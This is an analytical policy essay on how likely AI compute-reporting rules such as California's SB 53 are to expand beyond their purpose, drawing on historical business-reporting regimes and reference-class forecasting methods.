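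Other agencies might still want compute reports. Competition authorities could use them to study a merger, tax officials to check claimed research costs, and energy planners to see where demand for electricity will grow. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have received the quarterly reports, also enforces controls on chip exports, so it could have put them to a second use with little or no sharing.

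The small number of reporting companies could make expansion more or less likely. A dozen rich companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while ordinary people in a database usually can't. But officials can easily handle a dozen reports, and a law that burdens only a dozen companies may meet little public resistance. The companies' staff are not united against expansion either. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI employees who support both bills, and another who likes AB 1 but worries about SB 27's limits on compute.

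The reports are also sensitive for different reasons than personal records are. A description of how a company protects its model could help someone steal it, and the company's training plans could help a competitor. Companies and governments therefore share a reason to restrict access. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to limit reports on the internal use of models to staff with "a specific need to know".

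The limits on incident reports are looser. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. If a federal agency later used the reports for another purpose, a coder might not know whether to count the agency as a new user, because the founding law names the whole federal government. Broad initial wording can make later growth hard to detect, as with the CIA's record systems.

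American constitutional law would probably do little to stop agencies from sharing compute figures. Lu notes that the Supreme Court gives little privacy protection to records a company keeps for its own business, such as the numbers a telephone customer dials. Courts would probably treat usage logs and compute purchases the same way. Lu also expects courts to uphold a reporting requirement, since it would cover only factual, uncontroversial information that companies already have.

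A customer's files are much better protected. Cloud customers can encrypt their files and keep the only keys, so a cloud company that had to judge what a customer's model could do might first have to build a way around the encryption. Lu argues that forcing a company to write such software would probably violate its right to free speech. The Constitution may therefore be a real obstacle to expanding from figures to files (greater depth, in Naarttijärvi's terms), but a weak one to expanding from one agency to many (greater width). This prediction rests on cases about telephones, emails and encryption, and courts could decide differently.

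The distinction also complicates a popular remedy for coverage growth. Maldonado wants Congress to replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on capabilities, because compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. Developers can test their own models against such a definition, but a cloud company would need the access Lu warns against to apply it to customers' models. A compute threshold covers more models every year, but officials can apply it without seeing what is inside them.

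### What happened to business reports?

Reports that businesses must file with governments resemble compute reporting more than fingerprint databases do. Governments have long required such reports, and some well-known examples had very different outcomes.

**Bank reports.** Since the 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the reports were meant to help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress added intelligence work against international terrorism. This clear expansion of purpose came 31 years after the original law and is still in force.

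The $10,000 reporting threshold has never been adjusted for inflation. If it had been, it would now be more than $70,000, so banks now report much smaller transactions in real terms. A fixed FLOP threshold has the same effect but more quickly, because training runs have grown far faster than prices.

**Toxic-release reports.** In 1986, Congress required industrial sites to report their releases of certain chemicals. Two years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the reports, nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994 and later added industries such as mining and electricity generation. In 2006 it let more sites file a shorter form, but Congress reversed that in 2009.

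Most of these changes expanded coverage, and the one contraction didn't last. The law's stated purposes are to inform the public, support research, help write regulations and serve "other similar purposes", so few later uses could fall outside them. Investors and campaigners can also use the reports without permission, because anyone can read them. SB 27's monthly reports would be public too, so a rule about sharing between agencies could not keep them to one purpose.

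**Business census returns.** The US Census Bureau promises to use companies' answers only for statistics. In the 1950s, the Federal Trade Commission demanded the St. Regis Paper Company's copies of its census returns as part of an investigation into the company's acquisitions. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that the law protected the returns held by the bureau, but not the company's own copies. Congress extended the protection to those copies in 1962.

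It seems better to count the bureau's database as having expanded, with a severity of 3 and an end date of 1962, because an agency had gained the power to use statistical returns against the company that filled them in. A strict coder might disagree because no return left the database. SB 53 could raise a similar problem. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the safety documents they publish, but they must keep the full information for five years. Whether another agency could demand it would depend on that agency's own powers.

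A 2021 US law required companies to file **beneficial-ownership reports** telling the Treasury who really owns or controls them, to help fight money laundering and other crimes. Reporting began in 2024, and officials expected it to cover about 32 million existing companies. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. This removed almost all of the companies covered, leaving only foreign ones registered to do business in the country, but the purpose of the reports stayed the same.

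By contrast, the EU's ownership registers were opened to new users and later restricted again. A 2018 directive gave the general public access, but the Court of Justice struck this down in 2022 because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

Three of these five systems (60%) expanded at some point, but only the bank reports (20%) still have the added purpose. Neither figure is a sound base rate, because the list favors memorable systems and would have left out a routine survey of cement production. People remember *St. Regis* because of a lawsuit, and the ownership rules because they caused a political fight.

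The cases suggest that business reporting requirements can be cut back quickly. Congress protected the census copies within a year, and the Treasury exempted nearly all companies from the ownership rules 15 months after reporting began. The US order on compute reporting also lasted no more than 15 months. Businesses are often well organised, which may partly explain these reversals, but a change of president was enough to end the compute order.

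Researchers could draw a fairer sample from records kept under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act generally requires US federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more people or firms. The agency has to explain who will use the answers, how, and for what purpose, and it needs fresh approval at least every three years. The office publishes these requests online. A researcher could pick 200 business reporting duties from 2010 at random and compare each agency's original explanation with its latest one. This would still miss secret and undeclared uses.

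### Do customer checks make compute reporting more like surveillance of persons?

The comparison changes if cloud companies have to report on their customers, as the Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule of January 2024 would have required. According to Lu, a report on a foreign customer's training run would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. These details could help the police, tax officials and intelligence agencies in many investigations unrelated to AI.

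In January 2021, during his first term, President Trump ordered the department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, in order to deter hackers. Biden's 2023 order added reports on AI training to this planned system. A coder who describes the original purpose narrowly would record a new aim, added less than three years after Trump's order and before the customer checks had begun. The coder would record that aim as ending in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order but left his own in place. A coder who describes the purpose as preventing malicious use of cloud services would record no expansion, because the training reports covered only models that could help with cyberattacks.

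Evasion could create pressure to expand reporting. Lu notes that customers might split a large training run into smaller ones, use stolen identities or hide behind shell companies. Banks had the same problem when people divided their cash into deposits just below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and banks now also have to report many suspicious transactions well below that amount. Each measure makes sense as a way to catch evaders, but together they lead to records on many more people.

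Identity checks cover more people than training reports do, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, including those who rent a single computer for an afternoon. Supporters of customer checks can reply that few customers will ever pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that nearly all of those will be companies, but this applies only to the training reports.

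Compute reporting is therefore best treated as two systems. Developers' reports about their own models resemble business returns, while customer checks resemble bank reports. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require the first kind. A law that revived the customer checks would need a separate and probably higher forecast of expansion.

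## What forecast for compute reporting would be defensible?

Two people could agree on everything that happens to compute reporting over the next ten years and still disagree about whether it "stayed within its purpose". Forecasters guard against this with the "clairvoyance test", which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could answer it without asking for clarification.

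### Questions that someone could settle

For the reports that California collects under SB 53, the main question could be:

> By 31 December 2036, will a public authority have lawfully used reports filed under SB 53 for a purpose outside the law's stated aims?

A clairvoyant would need to know which aims the forecast means. One of the 16 findings the California Legislature wrote into SB 53 is that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A competition authority that used an incident report to oppose a merger could claim to serve that aim. According to the finding on incident reports, the reports exist to inform the authorities of risks to public safety and help them respond. This narrower finding is the better baseline, because coders should describe a purpose as precisely as the founding law does.

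The word "used" is also ambiguous. State officials may already pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, so the answer should depend on what the recipient does with them. According to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, an overview by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the state must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, so publishing them wouldn't count as a new use. "Lawfully" excludes an official who reads a report out of curiosity, but includes any new use that the legislature permits later.

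The question must also specify the evidence that would settle it, such as a statute, a court record or a published audit, so it covers only expansions that become public. If 30% of such systems expand within ten years and outsiders learn of two thirds of those expansions before the question closes, the right forecast is 20%.

Other changes need their own questions, with the same deadline:

| Event | Question |
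|---|---|
| Abolition | Will SB 53's reporting duties have ended without another law taking over the reports? |
| Coverage growth | Will California have extended the duties to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or less? |
| Safeguard rollback | Will California have repealed the "need to know" limit on who may read reports about internal models? |

The main question should stay open even if California abolishes the duties, because the state could still find a new use for the old reports.

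Coverage could shrink as well as grow. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but that regulators should raise it if the models above it turn out to pose little risk. From 2027, California's technology department must annually review the definitions that determine who reports, so there will be regular opportunities to change them.

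### Starting from similar cases

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues were preparing a textbook for Israeli high schools. He asked each of them to write down how long it would take, and the guesses ranged from about 18 to 30 months. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. Kahneman recalls, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), that the expert said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The group continued anyway and needed eight more years.

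Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the first way of thinking the inside view, because people reason from the details of their own project. The expert's second answer took the outside view, which starts from what happened to similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, a method based on the outside view. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution.

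The expert's figures came from memory, so they could have the same bias as the record of function creep. The expert may never have heard of teams that quietly gave up after a month.

Some evidence that the method works comes from construction. Britain made it mandatory for large public projects in 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) found an average cost overrun of 5% in 39 British transport projects approved after the mandate, compared with 38% in an earlier government study of 50 large projects. The British government wanted half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used another method, the target was 70%, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

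These results are encouraging, but the method adds money to budgets, so they show that budgets became more realistic. Construction may not have become cheaper. Park also counted only completed projects, leaving out those that governments cancelled.

Forecasts of political events are closer to the question about compute reporting. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. They trained software to recognise when forecasters justified a prediction by comparing the event with similar past ones, and found that the most accurate forecasters did this more often. Earlier evidence relied on forecasters' own accounts of their methods. The finding is a correlation, and good forecasters may have other habits that explain their success.

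Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and other forecasters how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also asked how likely borders were to change. By 2022 they could check the forecasts. Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than a formula that gave every country the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than the other forecasters. The samples were small, with 15 nuclear specialists across both years, but the results suggest that knowledge of a particular case can sometimes improve on a base rate. It is hard to know beforehand which specialists have that kind of knowledge.

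### What can a small count show?

Suppose a researcher follows 10 police databases and 20 systems that collect confidential business reports for ten years, and finds that 8 of the databases and 3 of the business reporting systems expanded their purpose. These counts are invented, and real ones would have to come from complete lists of each kind of system.

The raw shares are 80% and 15%, but small samples often give extreme results by luck. One way to allow for this is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the count begins. If k of n systems then expand, the chance that the next one will is:

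estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the share the researcher would get after adding one imaginary system that expanded and one that didn't. It gives 9/12, or 75%, for class A and 4/22, or 18%, for class B. The true rate has a 95% chance of being between 48% and 94% in class A, and between 5% and 36% in class B.

Compute reporting has something in common with both classes, so a forecaster might take a weighted average. With a weight of 30% on class A and 70% on class B, the forecast is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 18%, or 35%. The last column below shows what would happen if both samples were twice as large but had the same raw shares:

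| Weight on A | Weight on B | Forecast | Forecast from twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 53% |

Doubling the data hardly changes either forecast, but changing the weights moves the forecast by 17 points. The choice of reference class can therefore matter more than the amount of data, and the weights are a judgement that nobody has measured. With these counts, a forecast that compute reporting will "probably" expand requires a weight of more than 56% on the police databases.

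In the interview, Kahneman advised looking at several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree. Class B deserves more weight in forecasting what happens to developers' reports on their own models, and class A in forecasting what happens to customer checks, which identify people.

Even if no system in a class has expanded, the true rate of expansion could be substantial. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it hasn't happened in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. By this "rule of three", 30 systems without an expansion are compatible with a rate of about 10%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no expansions would be 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

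The 10% is an upper limit and a poor best estimate. A uniform prior gives 1/32, or 3%, and another standard prior gives 1.6%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show that using the upper limit out of caution can lead to understating a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate overstated the likelihood of a false alarm and put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%. With their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, her chance was about 5%.

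### How far should safeguards lower the forecast?

Supporters of compute reporting can point to safeguards such as bans on sharing the data, or sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A forecaster should be careful about lowering the estimated chance of expansion because of these safeguards. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), planners who treat their project as less risky than its reference class may bring optimism back into the estimate unless they have objective evidence.

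Comparing systems that have a safeguard with systems that don't is weak evidence, because governments may grant strict limits mainly where hardly anyone wants the data. Suppose that 10% of systems under weak pressure expand, that 50% of those under strong pressure do, and that a ban on sharing makes no difference at all:

| | Under weak pressure | Under strong pressure | Share that expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
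| 100 systems with a ban | 80, of which 8 expand | 20, of which 10 expand | 18% |
| 100 systems without one | 20, of which 2 expand | 80, of which 40 expand | 42% |

The ban prevents no expansions, but it seems to prevent more than half of them. Statisticians call this confounding. It can also make an effective ban look useless, if legislators write the strictest limits where they expect the most pressure. To find the real effect, a researcher would have to compare systems that were under similar pressure before the law passed. The number of agencies that had asked for the data might be a workable measure of that pressure.

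SB 53 shows how the same politics can shape a law's safeguards and its other provisions. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed developers' internal risk assessments from public disclosure. The state now receives confidential summaries instead. If developers had enough influence to win these changes, they might also be able to block a new use of their reports, whether or not the reports were confidential.

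The effect of a sunset clause depends largely on how often legislatures renew the law. Suppose a system has a 3.5% chance of expanding each year, or 30% over ten years, and its law expires after five. With a 50% chance of renewal, the ten-year forecast falls to 23%. With a 90% chance, it falls only to 29%, so the clause makes almost no difference. Sweden's 2007 surveillance act was due to expire at the end of 2010 and is still in force. A renewal debate could also give agencies an opportunity to ask for new uses.

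Without good evidence, the forecaster should publish a range of 14% to 35%. The forecast would stay at 35% if the difference between 18% and 42% were all confounding. If the ban caused the whole difference, it would cut the odds of expansion by about 70%, which would lower the forecast to 14%. The forecaster should also check whether the systems in the reference class already had such a ban, because adjusting for it would then count it twice.

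### Can a low rate still justify opposition?

An opponent of compute reporting could accept a low forecast and still object that one severe expansion would be too many. Censuses may hardly ever become tools of repression, but the US Army used the 1940 census against Japanese Americans, and restoring confidentiality could not undo the harm. A government might use what compute reports reveal about training plans to control who can develop advanced AI. Hackers might also steal the reports, and they would then have a permanent copy.

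This is a serious objection, and a low base rate alone isn't enough to answer it. The usual reply is to compare expected harms (the probability of each harm times its size), including the harms of having no reporting. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds help regulators see risks of large-scale harm and make companies invest in understanding those risks. SB 53 addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

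Suppose reporting has a 1% chance of leading to a severe expansion that does $20 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $200 million. If reporting also lowers the chance of a $50 billion AI disaster by one percentage point, its expected benefit is $500 million and it is worth having. If it lowers that chance by only 0.2 points, the expected benefit is $100 million, which is less than the expected harm.

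Both sides can easily use the wrong probability. Opponents need the chance of a severe expansion, which is much smaller than the chance of any expansion. If 20% of systems expand and one in twenty of those expansions is severe, the chance of a severe expansion is 1%. Supporters need the reduction in the risk of disaster that reporting would bring, because a disaster could still happen with reporting in place. Using an upper limit for one risk and a best estimate for the other repeats the mistake in the baby's test.

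The reply is weak where severity is hard to measure. Nobody knows what dollar value to put on a loss of political freedom, and if the harm were $100 billion instead of $20 billion, the reports in the first example would no longer be worth having. The probability is also uncertain, because by the rule of three, a list of 200 systems with no severe expansions would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%.

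An expected value is also an average over many repetitions. Park notes that this is a limitation in planning, because governments rarely repeat the same project many times. It matters even more for a country that might lose its freedoms once and for good. That is a reason to give irreversible harm extra weight, but deaths in an AI disaster would also be irreversible, so the same extra weight applies to them.

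Legislators can also reduce the possible harm by collecting less information. Lu suggests limiting reports to objective usage figures, and describes technology that could show regulators whether a customer was complying without revealing anything else. Lu concedes that the less regulators learn, the less useful the reports may be. Still, the risk of a rare but severe expansion seems a better argument for narrow reports than for no reports, as long as the narrow ones would still reveal the dangers they are meant to.

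### A checklist for a published base rate

Readers of a published base rate for surveillance systems should be able to find answers to seven questions:

1. Which list did the researchers take the systems from, and was it complete?
2. What did they count as an expansion, and did they settle this before looking at the cases?
3. How long did they follow each system, and what did they do about young and abolished ones?
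4. Did the coders work blind? One team could write down each system's original purpose from its founding law, without knowing what happened later, while another records the later uses.
5. How many expansions did the researchers probably miss, and what is that estimate based on?
6. How wide is the margin of error, after allowing for systems that copied one another?
7. What would the rate be under the reference class that a critic would choose? If one class gives 18% and another 75%, the researchers should publish both.
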